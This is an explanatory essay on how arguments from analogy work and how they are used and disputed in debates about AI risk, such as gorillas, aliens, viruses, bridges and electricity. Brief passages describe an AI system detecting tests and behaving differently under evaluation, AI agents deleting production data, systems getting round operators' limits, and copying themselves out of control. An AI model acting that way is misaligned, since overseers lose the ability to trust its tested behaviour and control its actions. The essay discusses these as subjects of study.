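# Analogies in debates about AI risk, and when they mislead

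## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak?

An analogy compares two things or systems by picking out ways in which they seem alike. An argument from analogy uses those likenesses to infer a further one. Lawyers and engineers often argue this way, and so do people who disagree about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some compare building powerful AI to the race for the atomic bomb, or to the arrival of humans among the other apes. Others compare it to bridges or electricity, which engineers learned to make reasonably safe. The gravest conclusion in dispute is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

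People use analogies in debates about AI risk partly because the AI systems that worry them most do not exist yet and so cannot be inspected. Archaeologists have a similar problem with dead cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes odd marks on the necks of Moche clay pots from the Peruvian Andes. Potters in Peru today make such marks to identify their own work in a shared kiln, so researchers inferred that the ancient marks probably served the same purpose. Analogy may be the only way to answer such questions, although archaeologists dispute this.

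### The form of the argument

The familiar thing that someone reasons from is the source, and the less known thing that they reason about is the target. With S for the source and T for the target, the argument runs:

- S has features A and B.
- T has feature A.
- So T probably has feature B.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, so the argument gives the conclusion some support but doesn't prove it. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Morphine also dulls pain, so he guessed that meperidine might do the same. The analogy gave him good reason to run trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans, and those trials confirmed his guess.

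The philosopher Thomas Reid made a weaker argument in 1785, when he said that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in several ways. His argument is easier to judge when it is set out in columns, a layout that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced in 1966. She used a three-way division that John Maynard Keynes had made in 1921. Known similarities are the "positive analogy", known differences are the "negative analogy", and features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target are the "neutral analogy".

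| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| Known likeness | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| Known likeness | has a moon | has moons |
| Known difference | mild over much of its surface | freezing |
| Not yet compared | supports life | unknown |

Any conclusion worth arguing for belongs in the bottom row until further investigation moves it into one of the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which matched real hydrogen well. When physicists applied the model to atoms with more than one electron, the untested features turned out to be differences.

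A difference between the two things compared weakens an argument from analogy only if it bears on the conclusion. Such a difference is called a disanalogy. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as if it were a fluid. Heat turned out not to be conserved, which was a disanalogy for many purposes because conservation is central to how fluids flow. Heat is also not wet, but that difference did not affect the theory.

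### Which likenesses count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to the simplest way of judging an analogy, which is to count the properties two things share. John Stuart Mill proposed roughly this method in the nineteenth century. On his account, if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any further property is 0.9. The first objection is that nobody knows how to count properties. "Has a moon" and "exerts tides" could count as one similarity or two, which changes the ratio. The second is that the list of properties is never a random sample, because advocates of the comparison collect similarities while critics collect differences.

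Counting similarities also gives weight to ones that have nothing to do with the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. In both cases, everything matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude from this exact formal match that congruent line segments do too.

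A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and the planetary scientist Christopher McKay used this to suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the case for life on ancient Mars is stronger.

The strength of an argument from analogy therefore depends on whether the shared features in each column of the table are related to the feature in the conclusion. Hesse required this relation to be causal. This explains what is wrong with Reid's argument as it stands, since he gave no reason to think that having a moon helps a planet support life. But causation is too strict as a general requirement. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including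 the colour of the light, the crooked path and the power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, only that they occurred together. Mathematicians also argue by analogy, and their arguments don't involve causes.

In 2010 the philosopher Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's requirement with two conditions. The source must have a clear connection between A and B, which may be a cause, a logical proof or a strong correlation. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

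Two cases can be alike in most respects and still make a weak analogy if they differ on the point that supports the conclusion. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle, because the maker could foresee the harm and the consumer had no chance to examine the product first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. Lifts are not much like ginger beer, but the passengers could not inspect the repair, so the same reasoning applied. Another court refused to extend the principle to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Although a crane is more like a lift than a bottle is, that difference removed the reason for liability.

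Bartha's conditions are a procedure for arguing about an analogy, but they do not score its strength. The philosopher John Norton thinks no formula could, because each good analogy rests on particular facts about its subject that someone has to discover. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal logic of analogy exists. So judging a comparison between AI and something else requires knowing something about both.

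The second condition also has a weakness, because it requires only that there be no *known* obstacle, and people who know less about the target will know of fewer obstacles. Mill dismissed Reid's argument because people in his day knew almost none of the facts about the planets that might matter. The logician Susan Stebbing judged it less harshly, because Reid had claimed only that life elsewhere was "not unreasonable". Bartha himself claims only that the conclusion of an argument that passes his test deserves investigation.

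### Why the readiest comparison is often a poor one

People draw analogies from sources that come to mind, without surveying all the possible ones to find the best. The psychologist Dedre Gentner has studied which sources people tend to think of. Her *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. Her earlier experiments tested whether people recall matches of that kind.

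In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993), Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus had students read a batch of short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk with featherless arrows and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and in gratitude he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Some new stories kept the plot and changed everything else. In one of these, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell its attacker the computers it needs, and receives a promise of peace. Other stories kept the birds and arrows but changed the plot, so that an eagle gives away her feathers and is then killed by an arrow fitted with them.

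In the first experiment, 30 students recalled the original story 78% of the time when a new story resembled it on the surface, but only 44% of the time when the new story had the same plot. Yet when the students rated how well one could draw conclusions about one story from the other, on a scale of one to five, they gave matching plots 4.40 and surface matches 2.80. The instructions had warned them against superficial resemblance, which might have biased the ratings, so the second experiment repeated the ratings without the warning, using different people. They also rated matching plots higher. The gap in recall was wider in that experiment, at 53% for surface matches and 12% for matching plots. In a third experiment, stories that shared characters and objects with the original and almost nothing else still prompted more recall than matching plots did, 17% against 7%.

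The same failure shows up when people have a problem to solve. Gentner and colleagues recount a series of studies by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, who asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a beam strong enough to kill it would also kill the flesh in its path. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people work this out unaided. Among those who had first read a story about soldiers converging on a fort, about 30% did. The figure rose to about 75% once the experimenters hinted that the story might be relevant, so many people had the right comparison in memory but did not think of it without the hint.

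Later work narrows the finding. Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the “retrieval gap”*, asked people which of their own memories came to mind as they read anecdotes of a familiar type, such as someone making up an excuse. When the excuse had an unusual setting, such as an art exhibition, people more often recalled memories that shared only the type of situation than memories that shared only the setting. The same Geneva group also reviewed about a hundred studies from the past fifty years. According to AlphaGalileo's *Content or form?*, a research press release, the group concluded that people recall memories by structure when they have a familiar category for the situation, and by surface features otherwise. Both results come from one team, but they fit the older ones, since hardly anyone has a familiar category for Karla's bargain or for converging rays.

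If that is right, surface likeness should have the most influence on which comparisons people think of when a situation is new to them, and much about advanced AI is new to everyone. The fact that a comparison comes to mind, or seems apt to an audience, is therefore poor evidence that its structure matches. However, the students judged structure well once they had both stories in front of them.

### Four jobs a comparison can do

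How similar two things must be for an analogy to work depends on what the arguer uses it for. An analogy can serve at least four purposes, and a comparison close enough for one can be useless for another.

Sometimes an analogy is meant only to illustrate an idea. Gentner (1980), in *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science*, cites the explanation of light in terms of water waves as a helpful model, and the explanation of chemical processes in terms of living ones, such as putrefaction, as a misleading one. An illustration only needs to match its target in the respect the speaker is explaining, and it provides no evidence that the idea is true. Listeners may carry over more than the speaker meant and conclude, for example, that light needs a medium to travel through because water waves do.

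A comparison can also prove that something is possible, provided the source is a real instance of the thing in doubt. The Antarctic microbes prove that living things can survive in a frozen lake, and a single such lake would be enough to prove it. To conclude that life is also possible on Mars, one must check that Mars has whatever keeps the microbes alive. Even then, the comparison doesn't show how *likely* life on Mars is.

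Refuting a general claim takes even less, because one counterexample is enough. Franklin's lightning argument, for example, refutes the claim that every good analogy rests on a known cause. The counterexample must really fall under the claim, but it need not resemble any further target. However, refuting "this always happens" does not refute "this usually happens" or show what will happen next time.

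Estimating a probability by analogy is far more demanding, because the source has to resemble the target in everything that substantially affects the outcome. Sources occasionally meet this standard. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. Two used cars of the same make, year, mileage, condition, colour and accident history should fetch the same price from the same buyer, if those factors determine the price. For most questions, nobody knows all the relevant factors, so the estimate is only as reliable as the guess about which ones are missing.

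Many disputes over analogies arise because people confuse these purposes. For example, a speaker offers a comparison to show that an outcome is possible, and the audience takes it to mean that the outcome is likely. In other cases, a critic lists ten real differences between an illustration and its target, but none is relevant to the point the speaker was illustrating.

### Putting a number on it

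When a comparison does bear on a probability, the arithmetic is short. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

Suppose someone puts the odds of a claim at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. They then learn that the target of an analogy shares a telling feature with the source, a match that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 4, a probability of about 33%.

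Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose the claim is true in 20 of 100 situations, and the comparison holds in 60% of the true cases and 30% of the false ones. The comparison then holds in 12 true cases and 24 false ones, so the claim is true in a third of the cases where the comparison holds. A comparison that discriminates this well raises a sceptic's estimate from 20% to 33%, which is a real change but still leaves the claim more likely false than true.

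If a second comparison is independent of the first and is also twice as likely to hold if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds double again to 1 to 1, and the probability reaches 50%. But if both comparisons rest on the same assumption, anyone who grants the first has practically granted the second. Given that the first holds, the second might have a 96% chance of holding if the claim is true and a 94% chance if it is false. The odds then rise by a factor of only about 1.02, and the probability goes from 33% to 34%. Textbooks advise that several analogies for the same conclusion make a stronger case than one, which is true only to the extent that the analogies could fail separately. Five comparisons that all assume, say, that a more capable agent always displaces a less capable one support the conclusion little more than the best of them does alone.

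There is a further catch. The formula applies to new information, and an analogy often contains none. If people on both sides already knew all about the source and took it into account when they settled on 1 to 4, then doubling the odds counts the same facts twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious difficulty for the idea that analogies confirm anything, and describes several ways around it:

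- Analogies may help to set the starting odds, by showing that a new hypothesis is worth taking seriously at all.
- People may revise their starting odds when an analogy makes them notice something they had overlooked, though no rule fixes how far.
- Researchers may gather fresh evidence from the source, as they do when they test drugs on animals. Some physicists and philosophers make the more controversial claim that laboratory systems with the same equations as black holes can provide evidence about black holes. Critics reply that nobody yet knows whether those equations describe black holes in the first place.

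### Reference classes and base rates

One common way to set the starting odds is to look at many past cases instead of one. A reference class is the group of past cases in which someone places a new case to estimate how it will turn out. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that group. If 50 of the last 1,000 drivers an insurer covered had a crash within a year, the base rate is 5%, which is a sensible first guess at the next driver's chance of a crash.

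Predicting from a base rate is still an argument from analogy, but with many source cases instead of one, and it still depends on which similarities matter. Every case belongs to many classes. The new driver may be 23 years old, own a small van, live in a village and have a clean record. Suppose the base rate is 12% for drivers her age, 6% for van owners, 4% for villagers and 3% for people with clean records. All four figures can be correct, even though the highest is four times the lowest.

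Combining all these details narrows the class to 23-year-old van owners in villages with clean records. Each added detail makes the class more like the driver but also smaller, so the rate soon depends on a handful of people. With enough details, the class contains only the driver herself and has no track record. A broader class, such as "all drivers", provides plenty of data, but that data is less relevant to her.

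Insurers manage this well because they have enough records to check which features predict crashes, so in effect they can test Bartha's first condition, the link between the shared feature and the outcome. A new technology has few records, and people can disagree indefinitely about which class it belongs to, as they do about AI. If the outcome has never occurred in the chosen class, the raw base rate is zero, and a forecaster who thinks the true probability is higher needs another rule, such as Laplace's rule of succession, to estimate it. When there are too few records to test the choice of class, choosing one amounts to making a claim about what causes the outcome, and the choice needs the same defence as an argument from a single comparison.

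## Which comparisons are used for and against AI risk, and what is disputed about them?

People who worry about advanced AI tend to compare it to living things, usually ones that escape control or lost control to humans. People who think the worry is overdone tend to compare it to products. Bartha's two conditions apply equally to both kinds of comparison. The shared feature must be clearly connected to the outcome in the thing AI is compared to, and no known difference should break that connection in AI.

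### Gorillas, aliens and viruses

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He inferred that the fate of humans would likewise depend on machines if machines became much more intelligent than people. Humans are weaker than gorillas but gained power over the gorillas' forests through language, planning and tools. If intelligence gave humans this power, greater intelligence might give machines similar power.

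The obvious difference is that gorillas did not build humans, choose their aims or test them first. How much this weakens the comparison depends on how well developers can set the aims of the systems they build, and the gorilla case offers no evidence about that. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) gives a less obvious reason for doubt. He argues that learning and tools, not biology, limit how well people perform most tasks, and that AI is one of those tools. People can use AI for their own purposes, whereas gorillas could never use human intelligence for theirs. He therefore sees the contest as one between people equipped with AI and AI acting alone, and he thinks people can win it. Someone who thinks that human partners would soon only slow the machines down will find the gorilla comparison much stronger. Even then, it supports only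 the conclusion that humans would be dependent on the machines. It doesn't show how the machines would treat them, since some humans poach gorillas and others guard them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that building superior AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever. The comparison implies that the aliens would not stay slaves. It fails Bartha's first condition, because nobody has met any aliens or knows how their abilities are connected to their behaviour. It works better as an illustration, since it shows how odd it is to plan on indefinitely commanding something more capable than oneself.

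Some people defend comparing AI to aliens because the comparison implies so little. They say friendly aliens are as easy to imagine as hostile ones, so the comparison is unlikely to give anyone a detailed but mistaken model of AI. The researcher Matthew Barnett disagrees. He thinks the word "alien" makes people imagine beings that share no history or concepts with humans and perhaps want to exterminate them, as in Hollywood films. AI systems that learn from human writing seem to pick up many human concepts, so at least part of that picture is doubtful.

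The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers to compare AI to an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain the longer it has been loose. This comparison is useful because, unlike the comparison to aliens, it specifies a mechanism. A virus is hard to recall because it copies itself and finds what it needs in almost any host. Software can also be copied, but a large AI model needs specialised chips, which someone owns and pays to power. How far the comparison holds therefore depends on questions that people can investigate: how much hardware a working copy needs, who would notice it running, and whether a system would try to copy itself at all.

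### Bridges, pens, toasters and maps

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that engineers develop AI like any other technology, in small steps, with testing and constant adjustment for safety. He borrowed Russell's remark that civil engineers say they build bridges, not "bridges that don't fall down". Pinker inferred that AI developers have the same reasons to make their products safe, because a product must be safe to be good.

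Motive only partly explains why bridges stand, though. The builders of the Tay Bridge in Scotland had every reason to want it to stay up, but it collapsed under a train in 1879. Modern bridges are safer largely because engineers understand loads and materials better, and they learned much of that from collapses. Russell himself doubts that AI has a comparable body of knowledge. He writes that a structural engineer can reason about rigid beams, but that people have very little experience with the assumptions on which a proof of beneficial AI would depend. AI developers therefore resemble bridge builders much more in their motive than in their knowledge, and they have that motive only for harms they expect to pay for.

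Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped to found modern machine learning, posted a mock dialogue about the invention of the ballpoint pen. Onlookers panic that people will use pens to write misinformation and hate speech, and a pencil magnate calls for the government to license pen makers. The joke implies that alarm about AI is equally silly, and that established firms may encourage it for their own benefit. A pen is harmless because it writes only what a hand makes it write, and because pencils could already do nearly as much. A chatbot that drafts a nasty leaflet on request is somewhat like a pen, though faster and more skilled, but an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) is not. Narayanan, who is no alarmist, mentions agents that deleted companies' production data. LeCun's joke therefore has some force against worries about what people will write with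 AI, but almost none against the worry behind the gorilla comparison.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, suggested that people untroubled by AI might be picturing a can opener or a toaster, a comparison he doesn't accept himself. He then offered a more sympathetic version, in which they picture a tool that people designed for a purpose. His guest, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave Google Maps as an example. The argument is that designed tools have never gotten out of control, so AI won't either.

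Cotra replies that Google Maps is predictable because people worked out what it should do and wrote code to make it do that, whereas developers train an AI system and then find out what it does. Barnett accepts this but objects that it answers a weak argument, one that better-informed optimists don't make. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who funds work on AI risk, did seriously compare AI to Google Maps in 2012, but that was before most of today's methods existed. Refuting the comparison in the 2020s therefore does little to weaken the best argument against alarm.

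### The charge that comparisons pass for arguments

In 2024 Barnett made a general case against the way people use such comparisons. He listed ten, including Russell's aliens, Carlsmith's virus, octopuses, the sorcerer's apprentice and the *Terminator* films. He granted that comparisons can explain a new idea or convey a mental picture. But he objected that people take them, and often intend them, as arguments, although they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave. Worse, he thought, they give audiences the impression that somebody has a specific and credible model of future AI when nobody does. This can happen even if the speaker never claims to have one.

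He also accused people of choosing comparisons for the image they evoke. Cotra had passed on a comparison between training AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. If the aim is to show that a carefully raised creature *could* turn on its keeper, the chimpanzee does the job. If the aim is to show that AI probably will, somebody has to explain why AI is more like the chimpanzee. (He raised the same complaint about comparing AI training to human evolution rather than to how one person learns over a lifetime.)

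Retrievers are tamer than chimpanzees because breeders spent a very long time selecting dogs for tameness, which nobody did with chimpanzees. Upbringing doesn't explain the difference, since people raise both with care. AI developers also select for helpful behaviour, which counts in favour of the retriever comparison. However, they can select only on behaviour they observe, and a capable AI system might work out that it is being tested and behave accordingly, whereas a dog doesn't know that a breeder is assessing it. How much this difference matters depends on facts about AI systems that can't be learned by comparing the two animals.

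Barnett recommended arguing directly about how AI systems work, and using past cases as evidence only after deliberately searching for all the relevant ones, including those that count against the arguer's conclusion.

### Judging a comparison by its point

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that whether a comparison is good depends on what it is used for. He argued that future AI will resemble aliens, domesticated animals and today's chatbots in some ways and differ from them in others. A physics textbook can compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string even though fields aren't made of string. Byrnes refused to say whether AI is more like aliens or a language model "overall", because he thought the question was useless unless someone specified the purpose of the comparison. He also objected that Barnett had presented his ten examples without their context, so readers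 couldn't tell whether the original speakers had used them well.

Barnett conceded much of this but was still bothered by uneven treatment. When he compared AI to domesticated animals on forums concerned with AI risk, people objected far more than he thought they would have if he had compared it to aliens. Byrnes thought the remedy was to stop objecting to the choice of analogy altogether. Another participant offered the innocent explanation that people with limited time mostly criticise bad arguments for conclusions they reject. That may well be right, but the criticism would still be uneven.

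By this point, Byrnes and Barnett disagreed more about how audiences understand comparisons than about logic. Byrnes's rule is enough if listeners take only the intended point from a comparison, but a speaker who follows it perfectly can still mislead listeners who also picture claws, spaceships and a hostile will. Both men relied on their own impressions of audiences, and Barnett said his memory of the pushback was unreliable.

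Others have defended comparisons as weak but useful evidence. Under one proposal, comparisons rank below explicit models and well-chosen reference classes, and anyone may answer one comparison with another, as long as both sides then discuss where each one fits. Another proposal is to use comparisons to find hypotheses. For example, someone who likens aligning an AI to steering a rocket could list what makes rockets hard to steer and check which items apply to AI, since the comparison alone does not show that alignment is hard.

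Another defence of analogies is that the general public needs something concrete. Few people enjoy abstract argument, and if one side gives up vivid comparisons, the other will probably keep using them. People who take this view suggest offering comparisons in pairs, such as the chimpanzee and the retriever, and saying where between them AI seems to lie. This seems like good advice and takes little effort to follow, but an audience's need for a comparison is no reason to think the comparison is accurate.

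Comparisons are also hard to avoid, even for writers who try. Barnett's own essay describes a future in which AIs are "born directly into our society", fill human-shaped roles and befriend millions of people. A critic pointed out that the passage sounds reassuring mostly because it makes the reader think of children. Barnett replied that he had set the passage apart and meant it to be evocative, and he then added a note saying that it was not an argument. But the critic also made the more general point that a suggestive description hides assumptions that an open comparison would show.

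Open comparisons can also move the argument onto the wrong subject. Suppose someone says that governments should regulate AI because, like cigarettes, it may do more harm than good. An opponent can reply that smokers die younger and so cost taxpayers less overall, and the two are now arguing about health spending. If the real reason for regulation is that AI could harm people who never agreed to the risk, the first speaker could have made the point more quickly by saying so.

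### The dispute over biological risk

A similar argument arose over comparisons between AI and dangerous pathogens. The critic who started it accepted several narrow comparisons. One is that AI is improving exponentially, and COVID-19 taught people to act early against exponential growth. Another is that states may pursue AI as some pursued biological weapons, because it looks powerful and they underrate the danger of losing control of it. He rejected the broader claims that AI poses uncontrollable risks *as pathogens do* and that governments should regulate AI *as they regulate pathogens*.

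The reply was that nobody can explain anything without comparisons. Even the sentence "AI runs on computer chips" relies on what the listener knows about other things that run on chips. One can reasonably point out that society lets millions of hobbyists experiment with programming languages but not with new viruses, and then argue that AI is more like a new virus.

These positions are compatible, since the hobbyist example only introduces an argument that the speaker still has to make. The comparison is harder to use for writing the rules themselves. Laboratories sort pathogens into containment levels using properties that scientists can measure, such as how a germ spreads and how often it kills, and then contain them with sealed rooms and filtered air. People who want containment levels for AI need some equivalent of those measurements to decide which level a given system belongs in. The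 comparison can suggest that having levels is a good idea, but it doesn't supply the measurements.

The broad version can mislead even when the danger is biological. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that someone who uses AI to help plan a biological attack still has to obtain materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can intervene at those steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. People who think of the AI system itself as the germ tend to look for protection only at the laboratory that built it.

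### AI as normal technology

Reference classes are supposed to be more reliable than single comparisons because they draw on many cases. But one participant in the dispute with Barnett remarked that a class is good to the extent that it is uncontroversial. When each side keeps answering the other's class with its own (people call this "reference class tennis"), the two sides are trading analogies again.

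The best-known attempt to place AI in a class is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They oppose treating AI as something like a separate species, and they offer their phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they deny that they sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones and classed AI as normal. They claim that the same long causal chain connects any powerful general-purpose technology to its effects on society. In their view, benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, which gives many people a chance to shape the outcome.

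When factories adopted electricity, their owners first replaced steam engines with electric generators, left everything else as it was, and gained little. The large gains came once they realised that electricity could carry power wherever they needed it, which let them rearrange the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan says this took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labour laws. He expects AI to follow a similar path in four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption and, finally, reorganised work. He thinks the last stage will take decades.

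This comparison does well on Bartha's first condition because it explains why electricity spread slowly. Organisations change slowly, whatever the new machine can do. The comparison also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI will stop improving, a point many readers miss. They said that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

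A sufficiently capable AI system could perhaps redesign a factory, which an electric motor could not, and this is the difference most likely to make the analogy fail. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identifies a related point as the main disagreement. The project's forecasters, including Scott Alexander, expect AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, with each generation of AI systems building a better one. They think the resulting models would make Narayanan and Kapoor's list of things that AI can't do irrelevant.

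Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better system does not remove them. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the disadvantages of the delay are obvious. These are good examples of obstacles that intelligence alone has not removed, but they are less convincing as proof that it never could, because some obstacles last only until somebody finds a way around them.

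Their wording has also become more conditional. In 2025 they said that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they conceded in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In July 2026 Narayanan called the framework, which groups AI with electricity, correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still doubts that self-improvement would put everyone out of work or lead automatically to superintelligence.

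### One technology, several classes

Electricity's slow spread is reassuring about jobs, but it is little help in judging the danger from criminals, who can use AI in an attack without first retraining a workforce. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a 2026 essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had agreed with them about the labour market but thought AI abnormal in its dangers, partly because new abilities surprise even the developers.

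For misuse, they instead compare AI to earlier digital tools that helped both attackers and defenders. Programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, and defenders came to rely on them. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software as a weapon, but later dropped most of those restrictions. They reject nuclear weapons as a model because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They acknowledge that the earlier transitions were painful, and recall a period when 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline.

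Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument about loss of control. They believe that people can control AI by limiting what it may do, without first solving alignment, and that this isn't especially hard. Narayanan adds that a world in which AI systems own companies and fire people would be a disaster for democracy whether or not the systems were aligned, so policy should prevent it. Electricity and encryption provide little evidence that such limits would work on AI, since neither could look for a way around its restrictions. A reader can therefore consistently accept the class for wages, doubt it for cyberattacks and reject it for loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that one may accept their economic argument without accepting their argument about safety.

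### When one failure is too many

In a 2023 reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Scott Alexander raised a different problem with relying on a class, which is what happens when a bet goes wrong. He granted that every technology carries some risk, since even the first vaccination had a minuscule chance of producing a pathogen that killed everyone, and that a world which never tried to build AI would be depressing.

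Suppose that civilisation tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. About five go badly and some people die in accidents, but everyone else benefits from the other five. Now suppose that it tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds, and that any failure kills everyone. People survive only if all ten go well, and the chance of that is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. When the same success rate can lead to such different outcomes, knowing what failure would mean for a particular technology matters more than knowing how often similar technologies have gone well.

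The argument is sound but depends heavily on its inputs. If each attempt had a 1% chance of disaster instead of 50%, civilisation would survive all ten about 90% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the assumption that a failure of AI would kill everyone. Alexander's example shows that a good average is not enough if failure is final, but it can't show that a failure of AI would be final. The historical record can also mislead, because nobody would be left to record a technology that wiped out humanity.

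### Can anyone test the claim that AI is different?

A critic writing in 2026 attacked the idea that AI differs in kind from everything before it. He argued that whenever someone cites a reassuring track record, people who hold this idea imagine a future system powerful enough to make the record irrelevant. They can treat superintelligence as outside every sample, assume that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, or describe the future system so vaguely that it differs in whatever way their argument requires. In his view, no observation of present AI could count against such a position, and this explained why people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

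He added that scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output, so people should not expect to predict an unprecedented technology by reasoning alone.

The first complaint is fair to some people who say that AI is different, but not to all of them. AI Futures Project names a mechanism, a self-improving loop, and a period in which it should begin. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor appeared in 2025, so the forecast will have failed if no such loop has begun by about 2035. The complaint also applies to the other side. If a framework's defenders say that no breakthrough in capability should count against it, the framework is also hard to disprove, at least until a breakthrough begins to change the economy.

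The point about history also weakens both sides' arguments. If nobody can agree on why earlier technologies had the effects they did, nobody can be sure which features of electricity made it spread slowly, or whether AI shares them. One reply to the critic sensibly treats past technologies as a good guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI but a poor guide to whether AI could do *all* intellectual work, because AI has a plausible way of doing that and television never did.

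### What evidence would favour one class

Much of the evidence that people cite in this argument does little to settle it. Thompson noted that American growth was average and unemployment was below five per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that, but so would someone who thinks the upheaval begins only after AI starts to improve itself. Both views make these figures likely, so by Bayes' theorem they barely change the odds between the two. Useful evidence has to be much more likely under one view than the other.

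| What to observe | Would favour treating AI like earlier technologies | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Use in firms | Large gains wait for years of human reorganisation | AI systems reorganise the work themselves and the gains come quickly |
| AI doing AI research | It mostly tunes speed and cost, where success is easy to check | It replaces the creativity of the wider research community |
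| Cyberattacks | Defenders with the same tools keep damage in check | Damage keeps growing although defenders have the same tools |
| Limits on what systems may do | They hold as systems become more capable | Capable systems get around limits that operators applied correctly |

Some of this evidence now exists. Narayanan's team measured the accuracy and reliability of AI models released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An employer can hand over the tasks that a system always gets right, even if they are only 70% of the total, but can't safely hand over any tasks to a system that fails at random 30% of the time. The results therefore support the view that firms can't yet use AI for everything it can do. They are weaker evidence that this gap will last for decades, since reliability could improve faster than it has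 so far.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI now. People who see rapid adoption point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a product isn't the same as changing how one works, and that almost a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. That figure dates from 2025, before GPT-5 began to switch models automatically. Use of the thinking models then rose sharply, because users no longer had to select them. The two sides would need to measure whether harder steps, such as retraining staff and rewriting regulations, can change as quickly.

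## What does the comparison with gravity switching off show?

If gravity stopped working tomorrow, loose objects would drift off the ground, the air would begin to escape into space, and the Earth would leave its orbit around the sun. People can easily picture this, but nobody prepares for it. This thought experiment can support two opposite arguments about AI risk.

A sceptic can use the comparison with gravity switching off to dismiss the risk, arguing that an AI catastrophe, like the end of gravity, is conceivable but has never happened and so doesn't deserve preparation. Someone worried about AI can use the same comparison to warn of the risk. If gravity stopped, centuries of experience with safe buildings would be useless, because builders gained all of it while gravity worked. Advanced AI may be a similar break, in which case we couldn't use experience with earlier AI systems to judge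 whether later ones will be safe.

### What the sceptic's version can refute

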